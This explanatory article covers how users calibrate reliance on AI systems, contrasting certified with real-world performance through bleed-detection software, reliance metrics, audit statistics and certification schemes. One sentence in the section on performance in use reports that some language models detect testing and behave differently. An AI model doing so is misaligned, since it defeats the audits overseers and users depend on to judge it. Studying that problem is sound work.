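# Calibrating reliance on AI systems: actual versus certified performance

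## Certified performance, actual performance and reliance

Anyone who uses an AI system has to decide how far to act on its output. Some grounds for that decision are formal, such as an auditor's report, a regulator's clearance, a certificate or a seal on a product page. The rest come from experience with the system. Calibrating reliance means matching the weight given to a system's output to how well the system performs on the user's own cases. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the 1980s, when researchers found that users of computer decision aids accepted clearly wrong advice. In the same period, operators' distrust of information from control systems contributed to accidents.

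### One hospital, three quantities

Suppose a hospital buys software that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Its radiologists must decide what to do when the software's result differs from their own reading of a scan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared one such product, CINA from the French company Avicenna.ai, on 24 June 2020. The FDA's record (2020) lists the decision as "substantially equivalent", meaning equivalent to a device already on the market. The performance figures come from the company's own study of 814 head scans from routine practice, which is included in Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, a listing of submissions to the FDA. In that study, the software caught 91.4% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 97.5% of the scans without one (its specificity), according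 to *Avicenna.ai lands FDA nod for Cina Head triage software* (2020), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. These figures are the product's certified performance, which is the performance that an audit, clearance or certificate states, or that readers take it to state. The second half of that definition matters here because the FDA's decision is about equivalence, but staff will remember the 91.4%.

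Actual performance is how often the system is right on the cases that a given user brings to it. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) measured it in Geneva for a rival product, made by Aidoc, in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. They ran the software on 2,153 consecutive emergency scans without showing the staff its output. It found 84% of the 331 bleeds, while the residents, who are doctors training as radiologists, found 96.4%. The reference standard was the final report of a senior radiologist who had checked the resident's draft, which may have favoured the residents slightly. Studies of the same software at five other centres found sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%, so a hospital cannot assume that another hospital's figure applies to its own cases.

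The performance gap is certified performance minus actual performance for a given use. If CINA caught 84% of the bleeds in some hospital, the gap in sensitivity there would be 7.4 percentage points. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that commercial tools for this task lose about 8 points between validation and clinical use, so a gap of that size would be ordinary.

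Staff opinion of a tool is separate from both its certified and its actual performance. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a US practice that reads scans remotely and has CINA built into its workflow. Only 32.3% agreed that the tool correctly identifies most bleeds, although the company's figure is nine in ten. The tool may have done much worse on this practice's scans than in the company's study, or the radiologists may have underestimated it. An opinion survey cannot show which, but counting the bleeds the tool caught and missed on the practice's own scans could. False alarms probably influenced the answers, since only 18.5% found them infrequent enough to be acceptable. Where bleeds are rare, most alerts can be false even from an accurate system.

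### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude. In a 2004 article on automation that later work still quotes, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser and reject a particular recommendation.

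In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on a questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

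Of the radiologists, 50.8% reported trusting CINA when it agreed with their own interpretation, and 3.1% reported trusting it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they act as they answered, the software hardly ever changes their minds, whether it is right or wrong. Finding out whether they do would require examining their decisions.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to count them

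*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance behaviour. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

Researchers apply these definitions in more than one way. Ten of the 22 studies compare only the advice with the final answer. Ten others follow Schemmer and colleagues and also record what the person answered before seeing the advice. (The remaining two use odds ratios to estimate how strongly the technology pulls people towards right or wrong answers.) Recording the first answer changes how a study classifies the eight possible outcomes:

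| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Without the first answer | With the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
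| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows where the person and the AI initially agree. If a radiologist saw a bleed, got a matching alert and reported the bleed, nobody can tell whether they relied on the software or ignored it.

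Researchers disagree about when reliance is appropriate. Wang and colleagues, writing on automation in 2008, thought that a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow a system that is right 99% of the time. Raees and Papangelis object that someone who accepts every recommendation of an accurate system is merely complying. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the system's errors have a pattern that a person could spot. If the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is right more often on average, but if they are systematic, a person who judges case by case can do better than either. A hospital facing random errors therefore has to choose its policy by the average figure, and a wrong figure on the certificate can lead to a wrong policy. It is safer to define over-reliance as following a system when one's own judgement would do better, and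 under-reliance as ignoring the system when it would do better. Both terms can describe a decision about a single scan or a habit.

Two measures from Schemmer and colleagues turn this into numbers. Relative AI reliance looks at the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance looks at the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept their own answer. Suppose a radiologist was first wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and switched in 15 of them. The same radiologist was first right and the AI wrong in 10 cases, and held firm in 6. Then:

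relative AI reliance = 15 / 20 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = 6 / 10 = 0.6

In 5cases the radiologist kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, which is under-reliance. In 4 cases the radiologist gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is over-reliance. The radiologist ends up right in 21 of the 30 disagreements, compared with 20 if they had always followed the AI and 10 if they had always ignored it.

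The same two rates do harm when the balance of errors is different. The Geneva residents missed 12 bleeds, and the software flagged 6 of those. The software missed 53, and the residents found 47 of those. The residents and the software therefore disagreed on 53 bleeds (6 plus 47). Had the residents seen the output, accepted it at a rate of 0.75 when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer at a rate of 0.6 when the reverse was true, they would have been right on about 33 of these bleeds (4.5 plus 28.2), against 47 if they had ignored the software. This calculation leaves out false alarms, but it still shows that the two rates describe the person, and that whether they produce a benefit depends on how often the system is right when that person is wrong.

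An intervention can also raise one measure without changing the other. Schemmer and colleagues gave 200 online participants 16 hotel reviews each and asked which were fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without (p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with them and 71.9% without, a difference well within chance. So the highlights helped people accept good advice but made no detectable difference to their resistance to bad advice. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, even though their reliance on the AI differed.

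The AI in that experiment had an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that half of its verdicts would be wrong. They gave participants no performance figure. A certificate stating the 86% accuracy would have been true, but participants who read it beforehand would have expected far too few errors on those reviews.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested several styles of explanation on 274 participants and found no evidence that any of them improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants accepted wrong recommendations more often when the explanations contained examples, although these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

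A single combined score can hide such a result, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that researchers still combine the two components into a sum or a ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. When a system is right most of the time, people can score higher just by agreeing with it more, without judging its advice any better.

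It is uncertain how far any of this applies to hospitals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. The measures also assume that a question has one right answer and that people either switch to the AI's answer or keep their own, but generated text gives them more options. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) observed 34 people writing customer-support dialogues with a language model. Participants often kept their own correct answer and appended the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted, and neither measure accounts for this behavior.

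### From test to reliance

Information about an AI system's performance can go missing at every step between the test and the reading room. An assessor tests the system, and a certificate or clearance records something about the outcome. Staff form a belief about the system, partly from that document and partly from what they have seen the system do, and then rely on it to a greater or lesser extent.

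One doctor in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* recalled a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity, and drew from it "mental reassurance" that an X-ray was most likely normal when the tool reported it as normal. That inference is fair as long as the tool is as sensitive for this doctor's patients as the briefing claimed. The radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted scientific validation, assessment by an independent body, and personal testing on thousands of mammograms before they would trust an AI tool. They also worried that the assessing body might be corrupt.

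The formal part of the chain takes several forms. An audit is an examination of an AI system or its maker against stated criteria. A product certificate is a formal statement, issued after an assessment, that a particular system meets such criteria. Regulatory clearance is a public authority's permission to market a product for a stated use. In its May letter to Aidoc about the company's triage software, the FDA (2026) again based clearance on substantial equivalence. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, not the accuracy of any one product. A certification label is the mark or seal that users see. One product can carry several of these. Aidoc's bleed detector, for instance, has an FDA clearance, a European CE mark and a British UKCA mark, according to an example model card (a standard information sheet for an AI model) on the site of HL7, a standards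 body for health data.

The hospital now faces three questions. Should its radiologists follow the certified figure or the record on its own scans when the two disagree? How do people actually respond to a label, a stated accuracy or an obvious mistake? And how should auditors change their tests and what they publish to keep the certified figure close to performance in use?

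## What an audit or certificate establishes

To produce a performance figure for a hospital, an assessor chooses criteria, draws a sample of cases, counts the errors, calculates how high the true error rate could be given that count, and issues a statement that gives the result and what it covers. Some AI certificates on sale are based on assessments that don't count errors. Before using a certificate to decide how far to rely on a system, a reader therefore has to find out which of these steps the assessor took.

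### From test to claim

The criteria define what counts as an error and how many errors are acceptable. For software that detects bleeding on head scans, the assessor must decide whether a false alarm is as bad as a missed bleed, and whose reading of a scan to treat as correct. Two competent assessors can decide these questions differently and therefore report different figures for the same product.

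Next, the assessor draws cases. The usual calculations assume these are drawn at random from the population the claim covers, such as all emergency head scans at a group of hospitals. If the developer picked the cases or dropped the unclear ones, the calculations do not apply. Even with a random sample, the result holds only for that population, so a hospital with a different mix of patients may see a different error rate.

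An error rate can rest on far fewer cases than the study included. The Geneva evaluation of Aidoc's software covered 2,153 scans, but only the 331 scans with a bleed count towards sensitivity. By the method described below, the observed sensitivity of 84% is compatible with a true value from about 80% to 88%, a wider range than most people would expect from a study of this size.

### How much a count of errors can rule out

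Suppose that the assessor finds no errors in 300 cases. The true error rate need not be zero. A system that errs in 0.5% of cases will get through 300 of them without an error in about 22% of tests, so a clean result is weak evidence against such a rate. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result falls to 4.9%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

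(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, an assessor can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. For any large test without errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. To rule out rates above 0.1%, an assessor needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

The reasoning is the same when the assessor does find errors. The upper bound is the error rate at which a test of this size would produce that many errors or fewer with only a small probability, written α, which the assessor chooses in advance. For k errors in n cases it is

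U(k, n) = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistics software. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the method in 1934. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not a bell-curve approximation.

A system that makes 20 errors in 400 test cases has an observed accuracy of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 3.1% to 7.6%, so the result is compatible with an accuracy of roughly 92% to 97%. A buyer comparing two products that scored 94% and 96% on separate tests of this size cannot tell which is better.

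An assessor can turn the bound into a pass mark. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses 400 cases, a 5% limit on the failure rate and a 97.5% confidence level. A system then passes if it fails at most 11 cases, or 2.75%. The pass mark is so far below the limit because chance can shift the observed rate considerably in a sample of 400. A system within the limit can therefore fail the audit often. By deVadoss's figures, one with a true failure rate of 3.3% passes only about a third of the time. Failing such an audit is weak evidence that a system is over the limit, and a user who avoids every system that failed will sometimes under-rely.

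A confidence level describes the assessor's procedure. At 97.5% confidence, a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, but the share of certificates that are wrong can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 systems apply, and 900 fail in exactly 5% of cases while 100 fail in 2%. About 17 of the 900 pass by luck, along with about 89 of the 100, so roughly one certificate in six belongs to a system that should not have one. The same effect makes most alerts false where bleeds are rare.

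Repeating the test also weakens the guarantee. deVadoss simulated deployments that came up for certification 24 times. Each time, there was a 30% chance that the version under test had a failure rate exactly at the limit, and the auditor ran the same test at 95% confidence. In 23% of these histories, the auditor wrongly issued at least one certificate. A reader who sees only the successful attempt cannot correct for this.

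A system can also have a good overall figure but work badly for one group. In another of deVadoss's examples, a system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of all other cases. An audit of 400 cases passes this system 85% of the time, because it contains only about four cases from the group. To have a good chance of certifying the system for that group as well, an auditor who samples each group in proportion to its size would need 31,200 cases.

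### When the count itself is wrong

The bound accounts only for chance in which cases are drawn. If the scoring program marks right answers as wrong, testing more cases only narrows the range around a false figure. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe how this happened in their own work. They were examining five public tests of language-model safety with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They edited 200 questions from each test in several ways. Changing a question's layout or wording should not change the score, but on most of the tests, changing its content should, for example by making a toxic statement harmless.

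They sort the failures they met into five classes:

- Edits that never reached the scorer. The program recorded a change of answer labels in a place that the scoring code did not read. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and BBQ, a test of social bias, none of these edits had any effect. A check on a different part of the program had put the share of ineffective edits at only 0.2% and 1.8%.
- Answers the program could not read. A text-matching rule recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA, and the program counted the other 56% as wrong. When an edit changed how Qwen phrased its answers, the score moved for that reason alone.
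- Scoring that departed from the test's own rules. Mistral scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. The score looked like excellent fairness, but the program had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so 0.99 meant an almost total preference for stereotypes.
- Wrong margins of error. The program resampled original and edited questions separately, although they belonged together in pairs. In one early result the range was 26.4 wide around an estimate of about 9.5.
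- A measure that did not suit the test. Qwen's BBQ score did not move when the edits changed which social group a question was about. Either the test had failed to detect anything or the model treated the groups alike, and the measure could not separate the two.

The researchers introduced another scoring error themselves while fixing an earlier one. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, the fixed program checked for two labels among the 50 most likely next words. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common answer. The resulting numbers looked publishable, and the researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

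Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and test. Their method could not properly assess three combinations, and three more relied on scoring that nobody had validated against human judgement. Two failed numerical checks, and the last two counted as exploratory. In one of the failures, Qwen got 34.0% of the BBQ questions right, where guessing would give 33.3%. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6.7 points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. No combination could have counted as confirmed, because two of the six checks were still proposals.

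All these findings come from one team's code, two small models and 200 questions per test, except that the example about margins of error comes from a third model that the team later dropped. The study therefore shows that such failures happen, but it does not estimate how often they occur in professional audits, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the five tests are valid. The study matters in practice because the false results looked ordinary, and a buyer would have had no reason to question a score of 0.99. To catch such an error, an outsider needs the scoring rules and a sample of the raw answers as well as the score.

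### The terms of a complete claim

Even a correct count says little until somebody states what it applies to. deVadoss argues that a benchmark score belongs to a model measured under one protocol, whereas users depend on a deployment, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, memory and the rule that decides when it acts. deVadoss proposes replacing the bare score with a "conformance claim", which fixes the following:

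- a frozen configuration, identified by a digital fingerprint so that any change to the model version, prompts, tools, memory or resource limits is detectable
- a declared context mix, which is the share of each kind of case the system will meet
- a failure limit, written τ
- two statistical levels, α for the certification test and β for monitoring during use
- an expiry, set as a number of tasks
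- a fallback that takes over when the claim lapses, and the class of operating policies that the claim permits

The failure rate in the claim is an average over the kinds of case, weighted by their declared shares. If q_c is the share of cases of kind c and p_c the failure rate on them, the claim is that

Σ q_c p_c < τ

If 80% of scans are routine and 20% are difficult, a system that fails on 2% of the routine scans and 10% of the difficult ones has an average failure rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. An auditor tests the system on fresh cases and certifies it if the upper bound on its average failure rate is no higher than the threshold τ. The certified claim holds until it expires, monitoring raises an alarm, or the running configuration no longer matches the certified one.

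For the hospital, such a claim might cover one version of the bleed detector at one alert setting, on a stated mix of emergency and follow-up scans. It might state with 97.5% confidence that the detector will make errors on fewer than 5% of scans, and apply only to the next 20,000 scans. After that, the radiologists would read without the software until somebody tested it again. A radiologist could compare each of these terms with the department's own cases, which would not be possible with only a figure such as "91.4% sensitivity".

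deVadoss's proposal counts every failure as equally harmful, which does not suit a task where a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm wastes a few minutes, although adding weights would be straightforward. The simulations also leave out grading errors, the problem Li and colleagues ran into. All the numbers are synthetic, and deVadoss has not yet tried the scheme on a real system. The definition is still useful as a checklist, because a reader has to guess at any item that a certificate leaves out.

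### What certificates on the market cover

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the one least like a conformance claim. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. ISO (2023) defines an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. The organisation sets the management system's scope, its own AI objectives and its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also lists the safeguards it considers necessary and justifies omitting any from the standard's reference list.

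An auditor then checks whether the organisation does all this. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out, the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the law. Two developers whose products have very different error rates can therefore both hold the certificate. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

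ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for certifying bodies, requires auditors to have at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. A certifying body may not sell its clients advice on managing AI. Before the audit, clients must report any information they cannot show because it is confidential, such as source code or raw data, and the certifying body decides whether an adequate audit is possible without it. These requirements give a reader good reason to believe that a certified organisation has the processes it describes.

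An organization can have a required process that is not effective. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) illustrate this in *CEDAR-42001* with an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. They split the standard's requirements into 159 questions and recorded whether the operator met each one. They also scored how well the operator documented, applied, monitored and improved each practice, and how well it connected the practice to the vehicles' technical parts. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the questions, but the researchers rated only 34.3% of those conforming items as high assurance. Other reasonable definitions of high assurance gave between 22.4% and 46.2%. Because the operator is fictional, these percentages are not evidence about real companies. Even the stricter score does not measure how the vehicles drive, and Surve and colleagues recommend technical testing alongside it.

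Some assessments do examine the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire that an assessor uses to examine one system's technical characteristics step by step.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) already offered certification to ISO/IEC 42001 when it announced three more assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the new schemes.

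| What BSI sells | What its assessors examine | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's management system | A certificate for the management system |
| Conformity assessment for high-risk biometric AI | Technical documentation, quality management and, where applicable, model capabilities and datasets | Help with preparing for legal assessment; formal certificates only after BSI's official designation |
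| Performance assessment for language-model applications | The finished application's output, for example its correctness, factual consistency and toxicity | An evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management assessment | How the developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The biometric scheme concerns conformity with the EU AI Act and is still a pilot. It covers uses such as identifying people at a distance and recognising emotions, but not checking that people are who they claim to be.

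Of the three new schemes, the language-model assessment comes closest to a conformance claim. BSI tests the application as the client has built it, with the client's own data, prompts and guardrails, so the result applies to that deployment and not just to the underlying model. On its sales page for the *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI offers testing against "defined, measurable criteria" but gives no number of test cases, confidence level or period of validity. Its reports to clients may include these details, so a buyer should ask to see the report.

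Germany's TÜV testing organisations plan to introduce a similar range of three certifications from the end of 2026, according to *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, a September 2026 announcement from their association, TÜV-Verband. One will check basic quality and safety requirements. Another will add a risk assessment, a document review and a visit to the manufacturer. Only the most thorough will include independent technical tests, which will cover selected properties of the system. A buyer who knows only that a product is "TÜV-certified" will therefore not know whether anyone independent has tested it.

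### How a process certificate becomes a performance claim

A hospital manager may read that a supplier "is certified for AI", remember that the supplier's software "is certified", and tell the radiologists that it works. Through these small changes, a certificate about an organisation becomes a claim about how well the software reads scans. If the radiologists then imagine an accuracy of 95%, they will think of that figure as certified, although no assessor measured it.

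In ISO/IEC 42001, "performance" can refer either to the results of using AI systems or to the results of the management system, and readers must tell from context which is meant. A company can therefore truthfully report that auditors reviewed its AI performance when they reviewed only its management system.

Advertising encourages the same reading. In a brochure for its certification service, BSI (2025) calls the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "a mark of distinction" and tells clients that it signals "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". BSI also promotes its newer schemes with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after validation by an external organisation. BSI earns money from such validation. The survey measured willingness to trust validated tools and did not test whether those tools are more accurate.

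Under ISO/IEC 42006, a management-system certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on an AI product needs a separate product scheme, although ISO allows that scheme to draw on the management-system certificate to avoid testing twice. Clients may put BSI's own management-system mark on websites, vehicles and business cards, but BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* states, "This mark shall not be used on products." Because customers often meet a software company's product on its website, this restriction does little to stop them from taking the mark as certifying the product.

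A process certificate can reasonably provide some reassurance, because a developer that assesses risks, keeps records and corrects faults has more chances to find errors than one that does not. Estimating an error rate from the certificate, however, would require comparing the products of certified and uncertified developers on the same cases. The standard, the sales material and the study by Surve and colleagues contain no such comparison.

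Certificates of performance can leave nearly as much unstated. Corsight, a facial-recognition company, holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification and in early 2026 also received BSI's AI Performance Mark of Trust. For the mark, BSI tested the system on controlled datasets, checked it for bias and assessed how it handled degraded images. Biometric Update's news report *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* gives no error rate, number of test images or expiry date. A police force can learn from the report that the system met BSI's benchmarks, but not how many false matches to expect from its own cameras.

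In its article on the BSI schemes, Biometric Update advises buyers to ask who carries out the assessment, what they examine, against which requirements, and what the certificate will be recognised for. The answers are enough to distinguish a process certificate from a performance test. A user deciding how far to rely on the system's output also has to ask how many errors the assessor found, in how many cases, and of what kind.

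## Why performance in use differs from the certified figure

A certified error rate can be accurate for a large test sample and still be wrong for a hospital's own scans. The hospital's scans may be harder than those in the test, or more of its patients may be of a kind on which the product does badly. The developer may have updated the software since the test, or the hospital may have bought a new scanner. Radiologists may also respond to the alerts in ways the test did not account for. Some language models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that needs its own kind of audit.

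### A different mix of cases

Imagine a system that errs on 2% of routine cases and 20% of hard ones. An assessor tests it on a mix of 90% routine and 10% hard cases and finds this error rate:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

A hospital then uses the system on a mix of 60% routine and 40% hard cases:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

The system handles each kind of case exactly as well as it did in the test, but its error rate is more than twice as high. Its certified accuracy is 96.2% and its actual accuracy is 90.8%, a performance gap of 5.4 percentage points.

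deVadoss gives a limit on how large this effect can be. Write q̂_c for the share of cases of kind c in the test and q*_c for their share in use. The distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences in shares:

D = ½ Σ |q̂_c − q*_c|

Statisticians call D the total variation distance. It is the share of cases that would have to change kind to turn one mix into the other. The transfer bound is then

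gap ≤ D × (p_max − p_min)

where p_max and p_min are the error rates on the hardest and the easiest kind of case. In the example, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 and the spread of error rates is 18 points, so the gap can be at most 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points, which is exactly what it is.

Turning the tested mix into the hospital's means replacing 30% of the cases. Each replacement raises the chance of an error by at most 18 points, so the overall error rate can rise by at most 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. With only two kinds of case, every replacement swaps the easiest kind for the hardest, so the gap always equals this bound. With more kinds, the gap can be much smaller. If the hospital's extra 30% were cases of medium difficulty with an error rate of 10%, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, while the bound would still be 5.4.

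The bound also applies when the system performs better in use than its certified figure. On a mix of 95% routine and 5% hard cases, the same system errs 2.9% of the time, so a hospital that went by the certified 3.8% would rely on it slightly too little.

To use the bound, a hospital needs to know the mix of cases in the test, its own mix, and the error rates on the easiest and hardest kinds of case. A certificate that gives only one overall figure includes none of these. The bound also assumes that the error rate on each kind of case is the same in use as in the test. If a hospital's scanner produces noisier images, the system may do worse on routine and hard scans alike, and the actual gap can exceed the bound.

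For a bleed detector, the simplest difference in the mix of scans is the share that contain a bleed. This share alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity, but it changes the proportion of alerts that are correct. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive emergency scans in Denmark. Only 7.5% of the scans contained a bleed, against 52% in two earlier studies of the product. When the FDA cleared this version, its stated sensitivity was 89.9% and its specificity 94.3%. With exactly those figures, about 94% of alerts would be correct if 52% of scans contained a bleed, but only 56% would be correct at the Danish hospital, so nearly half the alerts there would be false even if the detector performed as certified.

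The certified figures did not hold in use. Only 21.3% of the alerts were correct, because the software's specificity was 74%. The mix of scans without a bleed probably contributed to the low specificity. Of the 203 false alarms, 71 came from thickening of the membrane around the brain, 58 from harmless calcium deposits and 24 from tumours or earlier surgery. The patients' median age was 67, and calcium deposits become more common with age. A developer who tests on younger patients will see fewer such scans and measure a higher specificity.

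*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) shows how much the selection of cases can change a performance figure. The study tested Transpara, a system that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, only on screening examinations that had led to a biopsy, so every cancer-free case had already looked suspicious to a radiologist. Sensitivity was about 95%, but specificity was only about 25%. A clinic cannot use the 25% to predict false alarms in ordinary screening, where most mammograms are unremarkable.

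### Averages that hide weak groups

A hospital with the same mix as the test will get the certified average, but individual patients may fare much worse. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, examined a year of head scans that a commercial bleed detector had processed. After they removed uncertain cases and bleeds following surgery, 48,208 scans remained, of which 3,136 contained a bleed. The software caught 81.5% of these overall, with large differences between kinds of bleed:

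| Kind of bleed | Share the software caught |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Acute (fresh) | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In a single compartment | 77.8% |

A doctor treating fresh, extensive bleeds can rely on this software much more than one following up patients weeks after an injury. According to Willemink's blog post for the imaging-data company Segmed, *Real-world validation still matters for imaging AI*, the final version of the study covered 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals. In that larger sample, the software caught only 72.2% of the bleeds in outpatients.

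The product's sensitivity at FDA clearance was 93.6%, 12.1 points above the 81.5% that Chavoshi and colleagues measured. The transfer bound helps to judge whether a different mix of bleeds could explain the gap. If every bleed counts as either small or large, a sensitivity of 81.5% implies that about 30% of the bleeds were large. The same software would reach 93.6% only if about 89% were large. A clearance study could have had such a mix, but it would be very unlike a hospital's ordinary caseload. The age of the bleeds cannot explain the gap by itself, because the software fell short of 93.6% even on acute ones.

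Products also have different weaknesses. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2024) tested another detector, Viz.ai ICH, on 4,203 consecutive scans. It caught 85% of bleeds overall and 94% of those within the brain tissue, but only 44% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The product that Chavoshi and colleagues studied caught 96.0% of bleeds in those chambers. The 44% may rest on few cases, since only about 390 of the scans contained a bleed of any type. Even so, a hospital that switched products without changing when its staff relied on them could trust the new one where it was weakest.

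*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 88.4% for commercial tools that detect this type of bleed. A buyer relying on that average would not have expected a sensitivity of 44% from any of them.

For a radiologist who reads every scan anyway, the software's performance matters most on the bleeds that the radiologist would miss. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on the same 3,902 emergency scans at a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which contained a bleed. The best product, from Aidoc, caught 90.3% of all the bleeds, but 17 (71%) of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed. The other two products caught at most 6 of the 24. Most of the bleeds that people missed were very small and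 shallow, so they were hard for the software to detect too.

A product's overall sensitivity can overstate how much it adds to a radiologist's own reading. Certificates could give separate figures for each group, but certifying performance on small groups takes much larger audits.

### Updates and drift

The FDA has cleared more than one version of RAPID ICH. The stated sensitivity rose from 89.9% for version 1.0 to 96.8% for version 3.0, and the specificity from 94.3% to 100%. Antulov and colleagues used scans from the summer of 2021, when the hospital was running version 1.0. Version 3.0 was the latest by the time their results appeared in January 2026. They cite a study by Yedevalli and colleagues that found a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 99.5% for version 3.0, in a sample where 10.7% of scans contained a bleed.

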